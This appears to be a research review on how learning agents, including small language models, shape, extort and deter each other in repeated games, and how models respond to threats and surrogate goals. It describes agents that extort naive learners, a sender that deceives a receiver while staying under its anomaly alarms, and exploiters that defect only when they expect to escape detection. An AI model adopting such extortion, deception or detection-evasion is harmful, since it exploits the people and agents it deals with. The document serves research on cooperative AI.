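The mixed group produces cooperation because its agents face two pressures. An agent playing against naive agents gains by moving from defection to extortion, since a naive agent can learn to cooperate if cooperating earns it more reward. When the agent meets other extorters, it gains by cooperating more. In the group without naive agents, no agent sees another learn within an episode or series of episodes, so there is no evidence that retaliation can change anyone's behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues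 also find that permanent mutual defection, an equilibrium of the ordinary game, is not an equilibrium in the mixed group.

They use the same two pressures to explain LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other agent's current parameters. If it simulates only a few learning steps, the simulated learner still plays much like the real opponent, who is also a shaper, and LOLA leads to cooperation. With many steps, the simulated learner drifts too far from the real opponent. At 20 steps, LOLA agents learned policies that extort naive learners, and they got low rewards against each other. Adding an ordinary learning term, which responds to the opponent as it is, improved the results.

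These experiments used exact calculations, but Meulemans and colleagues also derived COALA-PG, a learning rule for neural networks that needs only observed play. Learners usually update from a batch of B games played in parallel. An action in one game therefore has only about a 1/B effect on the other agent's update, but that update affects all B games that follow. To account for this, COALA-PG credits each action with the current episode's reward multiplied by 1/B, plus later episodes' rewards averaged over the batch. It then adds up the resulting updates across the batch instead of averaging them. M-FOS, an earlier shaping method, gives the current episode too much weight.

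In a mixed group, networks trained with COALA-PG cooperated with each other and extorted the naive agents, without being told which kind they faced. The same networks trained with the M-FOS rule ended in mutual defection. When trained only against naive agents, the COALA-PG networks kept the naive agents' defection rate low early in a series of episodes, then exploited them towards the end, when little future learning was left to influence.

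The pattern also appeared in a small video game, CleanUp-lite. Two players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow faster if someone spends time cleaning a river, and each can temporarily freeze the other. COALA-PG agents got naive agents to do more of the cleaning and less of the freezing. The naive agents still earned more than they did against agents trained by the comparison methods. Two COALA-PG agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often.

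### Learning within a single game

Meulemans and colleagues needed two kinds of agent, one that learns quickly and one that learns slowly. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, got a similar result with a single kind that learns both ways. Their agents are neural networks that remember everything that has happened in the current game. Training changes a network's weights between games. During a game the weights stay fixed, but the network can still learn in context, by inferring from the other player's moves what kind of opponent it has and adapting its play.

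Each game lasts 100 rounds, with the same payoffs as in the 2024 paper. A learning agent plays half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed policy drawn at random. A fixed policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learning agents aren't told which kind of opponent they face.

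Weis and colleagues trained agents with A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, and with an algorithm they call predictive policy improvement. The second algorithm trains a network to predict the course of a game, uses it to simulate 15 rounds ahead, and shifts the policy towards the actions that lead to more reward in the simulation. With either algorithm, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, in results plotted over ten random seeds.

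They then took the process apart in four steps:

1. They trained an agent only against fixed policies. It learned to identify an opponent during the game and adjust to a best response.
2. They froze that agent's weights, so it could adapt within a game but not between games, and trained a second agent against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, using the first agent's habit of adapting to draw it into lopsided cooperation.
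3. They let two of these extorters train against each other. Each one's extortion pushed the other to cooperate more as the game went on, and training then built the extra cooperation into their weights.
4. They put everything together in the mixed pool. The fixed opponents gave agents a constant reason to keep adapting, which left them open to extortion by other learners, and the mutual extortion led to cooperation.

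The evidence for the third step is weaker with A2C. The A2C extorters moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting, depending on the random seed. Since A2C agents do learn to cooperate in the mixed pool, the fixed opponents may help keep cooperation stable as well as get it started. In the second step, the A2C exploiter averaged about 1.25 a round, more than the 1 it would have got from mutual cooperation. The other algorithm's exploiter averaged only about 0.9, so both players did worse than under mutual cooperation, though the exploiter still got more than its opponent.

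Two further experiments removed parts of the set-up, and both ended in mutual defection. In one, agents were told at the start of each game which opponent they had, receiving a fixed policy's probabilities or, if the opponent was another learner, a string of zeros. They no longer had to work this out during play, so another learner had little adaptation to exploit. In the other, the agents never met fixed policies. The agents that simulate ahead had previously begun their training on games between random fixed policies, and Weis and colleagues replaced those games with random sequences of moves. Without varied opponents, agents had no reason to develop a general ability to adapt.

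Perfect reasoners would not normally cooperate in a game with a known last round, as the chain store game showed. Weis and colleagues use 100 rounds to approximate an endless game and say this is good enough for networks this small. A more capable network might learn to defect near the end, and defection could then spread back to earlier rounds.

### A response the agents have seen

These agents learn from conditional play they have sampled, whereas the entrant has to judge a price war that never happens. A random fixed policy sometimes retaliates against defection and sometimes doesn't. Over many training games, an agent sees both responses and learns how each affects its reward.

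Within a game, an agent learns very little from a threat that has never been carried out. Suppose it has a fixed opponent and both have cooperated from the start. After seeing the opponent cooperate nine times following mutual cooperation, an ideal reasoner would put the chance that it does so again at 10/11. But its estimate of how likely the opponent is to cooperate after the agent alone defects would still be one half, because the five probabilities were drawn independently. The agent has to defect to find out, and with 100 rounds to play, one such test is a fairly small sacrifice.

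We can apply the test for deterrence from the entry game. Suppose two opponents have cooperated in every round so far, but only one would retaliate against a defection. An agent that sees only their moves has to treat them alike. It might avoid defecting against both because most cooperative opponents it met in training did retaliate. That would be a general kind of deterrence, based on experience with similar opponents. But the agent can't respond to an individual opponent's plan before seeing some of it.

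The experiment that gave agents the opponent's probabilities comes closer, since an agent could read in advance how a fixed opponent would respond to a defection. Researchers could change only the probability of a response that hasn't yet occurred and see whether the agent's play changes. In the final pairs of cooperating learners, they could force one learner to defect, as Calvano and colleagues did with pricing algorithms, to see whether the other retaliates and whether defecting lowers the defector's payoff.

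### Rewarding an agent for reciprocating

Another way to shape a learner is to pair it with an agent that gets extra reward for returning favours and injuries. Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024) call such agents Reciprocators in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*. A Reciprocator estimates how much each of the other agent's actions raised or lowered its own expected reward, compared with what that agent's usual mix of actions would have given it. It makes the same estimate of its own effect on the other agent, and keeps a running balance of the first amount minus the second.

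The extra reward is the balance multiplied by the effect of the Reciprocator's next action on the other agent. If the balance is +2, an action that raises the other's expected reward by 0.5 earns an extra reward of 1, and the balance falls to +1.5. If the balance is −2, an action that lowers the other's expected reward by 0.5 also earns an extra reward of 1, and the balance rises to −1.5. The designer has given the agent its own incentive to retaliate, which makes the threat credible, and the balance limits how long the retaliation lasts.

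With the payoffs that Foerster and colleagues used, a Reciprocator got −1.03 a round against an ordinary learner, which got −1.06, so both were close to full mutual cooperation. M-FOS slightly exploited the Reciprocator, getting −0.98 to its −1.06. In the coin game, two Reciprocators also learned to collect mostly their own coins. They earned about 8 points over 32 steps, compared with about 2 for LOLA agents that had to estimate each other's policies.

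When Zhou and colleagues trained the agents on sampled games instead of exact values, cooperation against an ordinary learner rose and fell in cycles. Once the learner cooperates reliably, its cooperation no longer differs from its usual behaviour, so it stops counting as a favour. The bonus shrinks, the Reciprocator starts to exploit the learner, and the learner begins defecting again. This restores the bonus, and cooperation returns. Successful shaping removes the variation it depends on, and threats in the entry game wore away for a similar reason.

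Reciprocators don't need to know the other agent's learning rule, but in these experiments they could see its actions and rewards. They also depend on a hand-picked weight for the bonus. One could object that two Reciprocators no longer face a real prisoner's dilemma, since the bonus changes their rewards. Zhou and colleagues reply that the bonus rewards reciprocation, which may or may not be cooperative. This objection is weaker for the results against ordinary learners, because the bonus doesn't change those learners' rewards.

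### Shaping between language models

In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether language models can shape each other's learning. They used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to play two-player games by writing one word or letter per move. One copy, the ordinary learner, saw the last round and updated after every episode of 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated only after five episodes, so its training rewarded it for the effect of its play on the learner's updates.

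In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and got 1 each a round. The shaper got 3.96 a round and its opponent 0.10. Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that the shaper's score is higher than any extortion policy of Press and Dyson's kind could earn. An extorted player does better by giving in than by refusing, but this learner could have got at least 1 a round by always defecting, so the shaper had steered it into a mistake. The learner may have become so used to cooperating that it rarely tried defecting and had little chance to discover its error, but we can't confirm this from the scores alone.

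The shaper also exploited the learner in matching pennies, in which one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they don't. A player that chooses at random breaks even on average, but the learner lost 0.99 points a round. An agent trained in the ordinary way did not exploit the learner like this, even when given the shaper's extra information. The shaper succeeded against learners with several different starting policies.

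Deterrence better describes what happened in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the worst outcome is that neither swerves. When two ordinary learners played, one ended up swerving and the other going straight, and which one swerved varied from run to run. The shaper learned early in training to go straight, and the learner playing against it learned to swerve. The shaper averaged 2.98 and the learner 1.01. The learner's choice was correct, because swerving is the best response to an opponent that goes straight. During training, the learner had also experienced the consequences of going straight, which it wouldn't have done with a purely verbal threat.

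Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt, where hunting a stag together gives the highest score but hunting a hare alone is safe. Nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled on hares, and the average score was 1.30. When one player was a shaper, both scored 3.96. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma that gave the shaper extra reward for mutual cooperation, the shaper also got the ordinary learner to cooperate.

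Garcia Segura and colleagues tested one small model in games with two possible moves and no conversation. They leave open whether larger models would be harder to shape or better at shaping others. Many deployed models don't update their weights after each encounter, so other agents can't shape them through those updates. But they do adapt within a conversation, and Weis and colleagues' second step suggests that this could be enough to make them exploitable.

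### Who has to adapt?

In most of these experiments, the agent that adapts faster gives up more. Press and Dyson's extorter never changes its policy, Weis and colleagues' victim can adjust only within a game, and the language-model shaper updates once for every five updates by its opponent. An agent that does its best against whatever opponent it meets is therefore in a weak bargaining position. In Zhou and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS got −0.65 a round against an ordinary learner, while the learner got −1.88, hardly better than the −1.98 it got against another ordinary learner.

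Zhou and colleagues warn that shaping methods could widen the gap between those who can afford a lot of computing power and those who can't. M-FOS, for example, trains on thousands of simulated encounters with its opponent before it plays. The balanced cooperation that Weis and colleagues found came from pairs trained in the same way, so neither agent had a lasting advantage. Agents with unequal resources could instead settle on an unequal split that still leaves both better off than mutual defection would.

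Refusing to adapt can also protect the weaker side. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. Tit-for-tat is one way this could work. A player that always uses tit-for-tat keeps both players' long-run average payoffs equal, so its opponent can get at most 3, by cooperating. An extorter that can still learn would do best to abandon extortion. But if the extorter's policy is also fixed, both players end up defecting permanently and get 1 each.

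## Can designers build in punishment that deters without causing lasting conflict?

The designer of a punishing agent has to decide what counts as a defection, how much to punish it, and when to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat settles all three with one rule, because every move is already labelled as cooperation or defection. In more complex games, cooperation is a long sequence of ordinary actions, and a partner that does something unexpected may be cheating or may just be cooperating in a different way.

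### Punishing just enough to cancel the gain

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, built a version of tit-for-tat for such games, called approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Their agent first trains in a simulator against a copy of itself. It learns a cooperative policy when both copies receive the sum of the two players' rewards, and a defecting policy when each receives only its own. The agent then plays a single game with an unknown partner and switches between the two policies.

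The agent starts by cooperating. If its partner takes an action that the cooperative policy would not have taken, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations start with the partner's actual action and half with the cooperative one, and both players cooperate from then on. The agent uses the difference in the partner's average reward between the two halves to estimate how much the partner gained by deviating, and adds this to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent calculates how many turns of mutual defection would reduce the partner's reward by more than the partner gained, with a safety margin. It defects for that many turns, then resets the total and returns to cooperating, whatever the partner did in the meantime.

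In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9, the partner gains 5 − 3 = 2 by defecting once. It then loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from one round of mutual defection, which is too little to deter it. Two rounds raise the loss to 1.8 + 1.62 = 3.42, so the agent punishes for two rounds. Under permanent retaliation, the partner would have lost 18.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under some assumptions about the game, a partner who knows this policy does best to cooperate. The main condition is that the value of permanent cooperation must exceed that of permanent mutual defection by more than 1/δ times the largest possible gain from one deviation. Here this is 2/(1 − δ) > 2/δ, or δ > 1/2, the same threshold as for permanent retaliation, so in theory the milder punishment deters just as well.

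The agent was tested in the coin game, where a player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour.

| Policy | Score against a copy of itself | Score against a defector, compared with what two defectors get | How much more its partner earns by always cooperating than by always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 68 | −58 | −41 |
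| Always defects | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Retaliates for ever after any unexpected action | 2 | 0 | −59 |

There are many equally good ways to walk to a coin, so the permanent retaliator soon mistakes a harmless detour for cheating and ends up doing as badly as the defector. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat ignores the detour because the partner gains nothing by it.

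Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new, selfish learner against fixed partners in the coin game. It learned to take every coin when its partner always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate when its partner played approximate Markov tit-for-tat. Both partners use the same cooperative policy as long as the learner cooperates, so the punishment must explain the difference. This is good evidence of deterrence, though the learner had experienced the punishment many times in training and didn't have to foresee it.

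The designers also ran into the problem of missing experience when they tried to replace slow simulations of every deviation with a network that estimates the value of each action. Cooperative players never take each other's coins, so the network had little data for estimating the value of taking one. To get usable estimates, the designers had to train it on additional games in which one player mixed cooperative, defecting and random moves.

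### Judging a partner by results

All of this requires the agent to see what its partner does. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) introduces an agent that looks only at its own rewards. The paper tests it in a fishing game where two players live on opposite sides of a lake and can't see across. A young fish is worth 1, but if a player leaves it alone, it swims to the other side and matures, and the other player can catch it for 3.

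The agent cooperates as long as its average reward stays above

(1 − α) × (reward when both cooperate) + α × (reward from cooperating with a defector),

where α is a small number that sets how lenient it is. In the prisoner's dilemma, with α = 0.05, this comes to 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85. A partner that defects in just under 5 percent of rounds stays within the limit and earns about 3.1 a round instead of 3, so the rule doesn't deter cheating on that scale.

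In a short game, bad luck can also lower the average. The agent therefore simulates many games between cooperators and replaces the expected cooperative reward with a low percentile of the simulated rewards, the tenth in the fishing game. A lower percentile means fewer false alarms, but more defection goes unpunished. In the fishing game, the agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. A partner can also shorten its punishment by giving the agent extra reward, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

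Results are a poor guide to whether a partner is cooperating when the harm from defection is rare but large. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed the video game Pong so that a player who scores earns 1 and the other loses 2. In a riskier version, the other player loses 2/p with probability p and otherwise loses nothing. If p is 0.1, a defector scores ten times on average before its partner loses anything, and then the partner loses 20. In short games of this kind, defectors exploited the agent that judges by results, but not approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which responds to the expected effect of each action.

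### A threat aimed at the designer

Many agents will keep learning after deployment, so how they learn matters as well as how they behave now. Clifton and Riché, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, treat the choice of a learning algorithm as a move in a larger game between principals, the people or companies that deploy the agents. A pair of algorithms is a learning equilibrium if neither principal could gain by deploying a different one. The other agent will punish an agent that isn't learning to cooperate, and this threat is meant to deter principals from deploying one.

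Clifton and Riché define cooperation with a welfare function, a formula that scores how good a pair of payoffs is overall. They use the sum of the two payoffs. Their agent, called learning tit-for-tat, sees the other agent's moves but not its algorithm, so it fits two models to those moves. The first, the cooperative model, assumes that the other agent is learning to maximise the sum and explores by some unknown amount. The second makes no such assumption. After every episode of 20 steps, the agent runs a statistical test of whether the cooperative model fits recent moves too poorly. If it does, the agent spends an episode playing a policy trained to minimise the other agent's reward.

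In the prisoner's dilemma and the coin game, two of these agents learned to cooperate. So did an exploiter that simulated the test and acted selfishly only when it expected to escape detection. But against an ordinary selfish learner, the punishments left both sides with low payoffs. A principal who foresaw that result would have a reason to deploy something else, but the experiment did not include principals making that choice.

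Clifton and Riché measured how agents using tests of different sensitivity scored over 4,000 steps of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two agents with the most sensitive test averaged about −1.24, while two with the least sensitive averaged −1.11. The first pair probably scored lower because of false alarms. An exploiter that expected the least sensitive test scored −0.98 when it was right, but −1.81 when it faced the most sensitive test instead.

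In the equilibrium of this larger game, one principal picks the lenient test 88 percent of the time and the sensitive test otherwise, and the other deploys the exploiter 12 percent of the time. The exact percentages are unreliable because the payoffs are averages over ten runs, with standard errors of up to 0.1, but they suggest that deterrence is incomplete over short periods. Over longer periods, every pairing of learning tit-for-tat with itself or an exploiter settled on cooperation.

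### Giving up on punishment that doesn't work

Punishing usually harms the punisher too. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) proposes agents that punish less often when punishment fails. A network learns which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punisher's reward, and more harmful actions bring larger fines. The probability of a fine starts at 1 and falls with the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defections.

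In the simplest test, each of five agents can put 1 into a pool, which is tripled and shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution, so withholding it gains 0.4. If the other four all fine a defector, a fine of just over 0.1 each should be enough to deter defection. In simulations, agents cooperated fully at a fine of 0.3 or more, even when the punisher lost up to 1.4 by punishing. At a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only if the punisher lost 0.4 or less.

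In four richer games, changing the probability of punishment made almost no difference when these agents played each other. In the coin game, their collective reward was 24.63 with the adaptive probability and 24.62 with the probability fixed at 1. Replacing the trained network with a random one reduced the reward to 0.01. These totals exclude the fines and the reward agents lost by imposing them. What the agents punished therefore mattered far more than when they gave up punishing. Giving up saved the punisher reward mainly against scripted opponents, which defect whatever happens.

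It also creates a weakness that Tang and colleagues don't test. Under their formula, the probability of punishing a constant defector falls towards zero. An opponent that learned this could keep defecting until punishment became rare, then continue with little risk of it. An agent that punished with a fixed probability would waste more punishment on opponents that can't learn, but it wouldn't reward others for continuing to defect.

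### Punishing what the agent can't explain

A victim of manipulation may notice that something is wrong without knowing what. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) studies this in an ultimatum game. In each of 12 rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of 1 unit. The receiver believes the sender either bargains in a simple way or makes random offers. Rejecting a low offer can make a bargainer raise the next one, but it has no effect on a random sender, so the receiver accepts any offer from a sender it thinks is random.

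A sender that can simulate the receiver's reasoning exploits it by opening with a fairly high offer, which convinces the receiver that the sender's offers are random. The sender then offers very little for the rest of the game.

Alon and colleagues have the receiver run two checks. The first is whether the offers look like those a known type of sender would make, which the receiver tests partly by compressing the sequence as a computer compresses a file. A run of identical low offers compresses too well to be random. The second is whether the receiver's total reward is within the range it expected. If no known type of sender passes both checks, the receiver rejects every offer until the game ends.

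The sender knows how the alarms work. To avoid setting them off, a sender that gains from keeping anything above 0.1 varies its offers and gives away more in total. A sender that gains only from keeping more than half avoids setting them off only when they are lenient. Random offers average half, so imitating them faithfully would leave this sender no gain. These senders respond to a rejection that need never happen, but they plan with an accurate model of the receiver, so the experiment doesn't show that a learner could discover the same restraint.

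Strict alarms also reduced the receiver's reward when the sender really was random. Such a sender offers 0.5 units a round on average, so a receiver that raises a false alarm after round 4 loses about 4 of the 6 units it could have expected from the whole game.

Spotting threats better doesn't necessarily help an agent deal with them. Kretchmer and Crandall, in *Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Threats in Mixed-Motive Societies*, gave agents a measure called fear. It combines how much a group has attacked others, how strong it is, how fast it is growing and how much other agents say they fear it. The agents played the Junior High Game, in which ten players spend tokens each round to protect themselves, raise another player's popularity or steal popularity. Two of the players were scripted to always attack the weakest victim.

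Fear on its own made no significant difference. Agents that evolved in groups of identical copies started with an average popularity of 100 and ended at 149 without fear and 147 with it. Agents that evolved among randomly chosen others ended at 81 without fear and 73 with it. Evolving with copies helped much more than fear did, because those agents learned to destroy the attackers and then support each other. The attackers followed a script and could not be deterred, so the study tests only how well agents defeat a threat.

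### When two punishers misread each other

False alarms are more dangerous when the other side punishes too. Suppose agents A and B both use approximate Markov tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma above. Each punishment lasts two rounds, and the threshold is low enough for one defection to trigger it. Both agents have been cooperating when A wrongly concludes that B has defected.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
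|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | defects | defects | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates |
| B | cooperates | defects | defects | cooperates | defects | defects |

B sees A defect in round 1 and punishes it in rounds 2 and 3. A has finished its own punishment by round 3, sees B still defecting, and starts again. Although each punishment is short and proportionate, the pattern repeats for ever and gives each agent a payoff of 2 a round instead of 3. In the coin game, where the agents had a threshold to absorb small errors, two of them still scored 63 out of a possible total of about 68. The risk of this cycle depends on how often errors occur and how easily a punishment counts as a new offence.

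Clifton and Riché avoid this cycle by letting an agent announce that it is punishing. The other agent then doesn't retaliate or treat the punishment as evidence of defection. In the example, B would keep cooperating in rounds 1 and 2, and both would cooperate from round 3.

But an agent could abuse such announcements. If A falsely announces a punishment, A earns 5 a round while B earns 0 and doesn't respond. The exploiter that Clifton and Riché tested doesn't try this. B could refuse to accept any punishment that its own conduct doesn't justify, but that works only if A and B agree on what conduct is proper.

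Two players may not agree, even if both want to cooperate. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

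Bach gives the higher total payoff (5 against 4), while Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more (2 against 1). Tossing one coin to decide for both players gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, and the product of those payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for always choosing Bach or always choosing Stravinsky. Each of these is a reasonable standard of fairness. If two companies train their agents separately and choose different standards, one agent may keep going to Bach and the other to Stravinsky, and both get nothing. Neither agent can gain from the mismatch, so neither is trying to cheat.

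Punishment makes such a disagreement worse. Stastny and colleagues also describe a coin game in which players can collect some coins only together and others alone. The joint coins benefit one player more than the other. An agent that cares about the total reward wants both players to collect the joint coins every time, while one that cares about equality expects the disadvantaged player to take a coin alone now and then. If each uses a form of tit-for-tat based on its own standard, the first will punish this as cheating, and the second will see the punishment as unprovoked aggression. Better detection wouldn't help, because both agents see correctly what happened.

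One remedy is to build agents that accept several standards and look for one they can both follow. Stastny and colleagues report that this significantly increased cooperation in their experiments. But flexible agents can be exploited. In the concert game, a second player that insists on Stravinsky can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 against a flexible opponent, whose payoff drops from 4 to 2. If both players insist on their favourite, they get nothing. Agents designed to avoid conflict can therefore still end up in it, for much the same reason that two extorters hurt each other.

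### Deterrence and punitiveness

An agent might also punish more than deterrence requires. In *Measurement Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Taylor calls this punitiveness, the tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers. The Center is concerned that conflict between advanced AI systems could cause vast suffering. Taylor distinguishes punitiveness from deterrence and norm enforcement, which can be desirable, and from spite, a preference for frustrating what others want.

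The severity of a punishment isn't enough to show whether an agent is punitive or is only deterring its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma above, two rounds of punishment are enough to cancel a gain of 2 if the agent notices every defection. If it notices only one in four, the punishment has to reduce the partner's payoff by more than 8, which takes six rounds. An agent that punishes for six rounds may therefore be punitive, or it may be missing most of its partner's defections. Punishing when it can no longer change anything isn't conclusive either, because the agent may have committed to it in advance to make its threat believable. A better test is to vary something that affects how much punishment deterrence requires, such as the gain from cheating or the chance of detection, and see whether the agent's punishment changes with it.

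Taylor asks under what conditions training a model to resist exploitation makes it punitive. The question still seems open. None of the experiments above was designed to answer it, but a few of their results are relevant.

Tang and colleagues compared their method with one that gives agents a bonus reward for punishing. In the coin game, both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins. Such punishment can't deter anything, because an agent that gets the same penalty whatever it does has no reason to behave better. This suggests that rewarding punishment directly, rather than rewarding its results, is risky. Learning tit-for-tat carries a similar risk because its punishing policy is trained solely to lower the other agent's reward, and only the statistical test and the fixed length of the punishment limit that policy's use.

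Agents can also resist exploitation without hurting anyone. In the Junior High Game, agents that evolved among random others under attack hoarded their tokens. Without fear or chat, they kept 62 percent even in games with no attackers, and spent only 2 percent on stealing. Those that evolved with copies of themselves also spent 2 percent on stealing, but they kept only 12 percent and gave away 86 percent. Being attacked thus seems to have made some agents defensive but not aggressive. However, these agents adjust only a few dozen numerical settings, and a language model might generalise from such training quite differently.

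A direct test could start from a task in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). A model and its partner each have 100 points, and either can give the other 50, which is doubled for the recipient. The model gives, learns that its partner did not, and can then spend 6 points to take 30 from the partner. Researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse exploitative deals and compare its choices with those of the original. They would need to offer penalties of several sizes, because with only one they could tell whether a model punishes but not whether it punishes too much. They could also vary how much the partner gained by not giving, to see whether the trained copy still adjusts its punishment to that gain or takes away as much as it can.

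## Do language models tell credible threats from empty ones?

A language-model agent usually reads about a threat in its prompt. Unlike the Q-learners in the pricing markets, it hasn't experienced the punishment, so it has to judge from the description how much the threatened act would hurt and whether the other agent would carry it out. It needs both judgments because a rival may well carry out a threat that gives nobody a reason to give in, such as baking a pizza, and may not carry out one that would do real damage, such as starting a ruinous price war.

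### Threats to do something harmless

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested how models respond to 101 threat scenarios. GPT-4 drafted the scenarios, and people reviewed each one twice and corrected most. In one, a dishonest company called ScamCo demands that a restaurant owner buy an entry in its online directory, and the model has to recommend giving in or refusing.

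Each scenario has three versions of the threat. In the harmful version, ScamCo will spread damaging rumours about the restaurant if the owner refuses. In the surrogate version, it will burn the same amount of its own money. In the pointless version, the threatener will spend the money on something neither side cares about, such as baking pineapple pizzas. Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gives in.

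The pointless version works like the check suggested earlier for the entry game, in which the entrant loses nothing from a fight. Models did badly on it in preliminary tests. Some never gave in to threats, while others, including strong models, often gave in to pointless threats as much as to harmful ones. In both cases, whether the threat was harmful made little difference to the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether never giving in is a reasonable strategy.

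Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that the second problem comes from the models' training text, which probably contains very few pointless threats. If somebody in a story demands $100 and threatens to bake nine loaves of very salty bread, the target most likely has some reason to fear this. A model may therefore predict that the target will pay. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. One could test it by stating in the scenario that the target doesn't care about the bread and checking whether the model still gives in.

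The researchers needed models whose answers varied across scenarios, so they rewrote the prompts. The new prompts told the models to maximise expected utility, never to give in to harmless or non-credible threats, and always to give in to highly effective ones. They also included examples, such as paying a kidnapper and ignoring a child who threatens to ban a parent from watching television. The rates in the main experiment therefore show how the models behave under these instructions and may not match how they would behave without them.

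The experiment also provides little evidence about empty threats. The harmful and surrogate threats in a scenario differ in how much they harm the target, but the threatener would lose the same amount by carrying out either one, and so has the same reason to back out.

### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld and colleagues built the scenarios to test a way of making threats less destructive. In their example, Alice wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob has left the decision to an AI agent. If the agent refuses and Alice carries out the threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business suffers.

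Bob can give his agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from what Bob cares about. The agent would care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 as about stopping her from spending $100 on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and this threat is as likely to work. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the agent gives in to 30 percent of threats, Alice carries out every threat it refuses, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000 in lost trade. Without a surrogate goal, Bob expects to lose $700 from advertisements, plus the cost of sometimes leaving the market. A surrogate goal removes the $700 loss without changing his chance of leaving the market.

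The agent has to respond to the two threats in nearly the same way. If it gave in to only 10 percent of threats to burn money, Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. If it gave in to 60 percent, Bob would lose the market more often than before, and Alice would have more reason to threaten him.

Even if Bob's agent responds to both threats in exactly the same way, Alice has no reason to prefer one over the other. Bob could make threatening to burn money the better choice for her by having his agent resist threats of advertisements slightly more. But the agent would then also behave differently towards people who ignore the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues studied equal responses, partly because they expected these to be harder to implement.

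Surrogate goals have some advantages over a commitment never to give in. They don't make Alice worse off, so they count as safe Pareto improvements, and Bob doesn't have to judge whether her threat is likely to succeed. But Alice must believe that the agent has the goal, since otherwise threatening to burn her own money would be pointless.

### Getting a model to treat two threats alike

Oesterheld and colleagues first tried a simple prompt, in which they explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat a threat to burn $1,000 exactly like a threat to spend $1,000 on harming the user.

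Oesterheld and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 in April 2024, so the model was out of date by the time the paper appeared two years later. They collected answers to harmful threats, including the written reasoning, and trained the model to give the same answers to the matching surrogate threats. They used 69 scenarios for training and 32 for testing. The answers never mentioned surrogate goals, and the researchers were surprised by how well the training worked. Training on GPT-3.5's own answers worked better than training on answers from the more capable GPT-4.

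Their other method splits the task into three steps, each with a separate prompt:

1. The model decides whether somebody in the scenario is threatening to burn their own money.
2. If so, the model rewrites the scenario so that the threatener would spend the same amount on an ordinary harmful threat.
3. The model reads only the rewritten scenario and decides whether to give in.

In the last step, the model has no information that the original threat was to burn money, so it can't infer that the threat would do the user no real harm. If it made no errors in the first two steps, it would respond to surrogate threats exactly as it does to harmful ones.

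To score each method, Oesterheld and colleagues compared how often the model gave in to a surrogate threat with how often the original model gave in to the harmful one. The score was the squared difference between the two probabilities, corrected for chance. The correction matters because each scenario had only 20 answers. Even if a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the two measured rates would typically differ by about 16 percentage points.

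| Method | How closely responses to surrogate threats matched | Change in choices about burning money when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | Much worse than the other two | A little over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The comparison between fine-tuning and the three-step method is weaker than the ranking suggests. Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. When they used GPT-3.5 for the three-step method, it refused to rewrite so many threats that they had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

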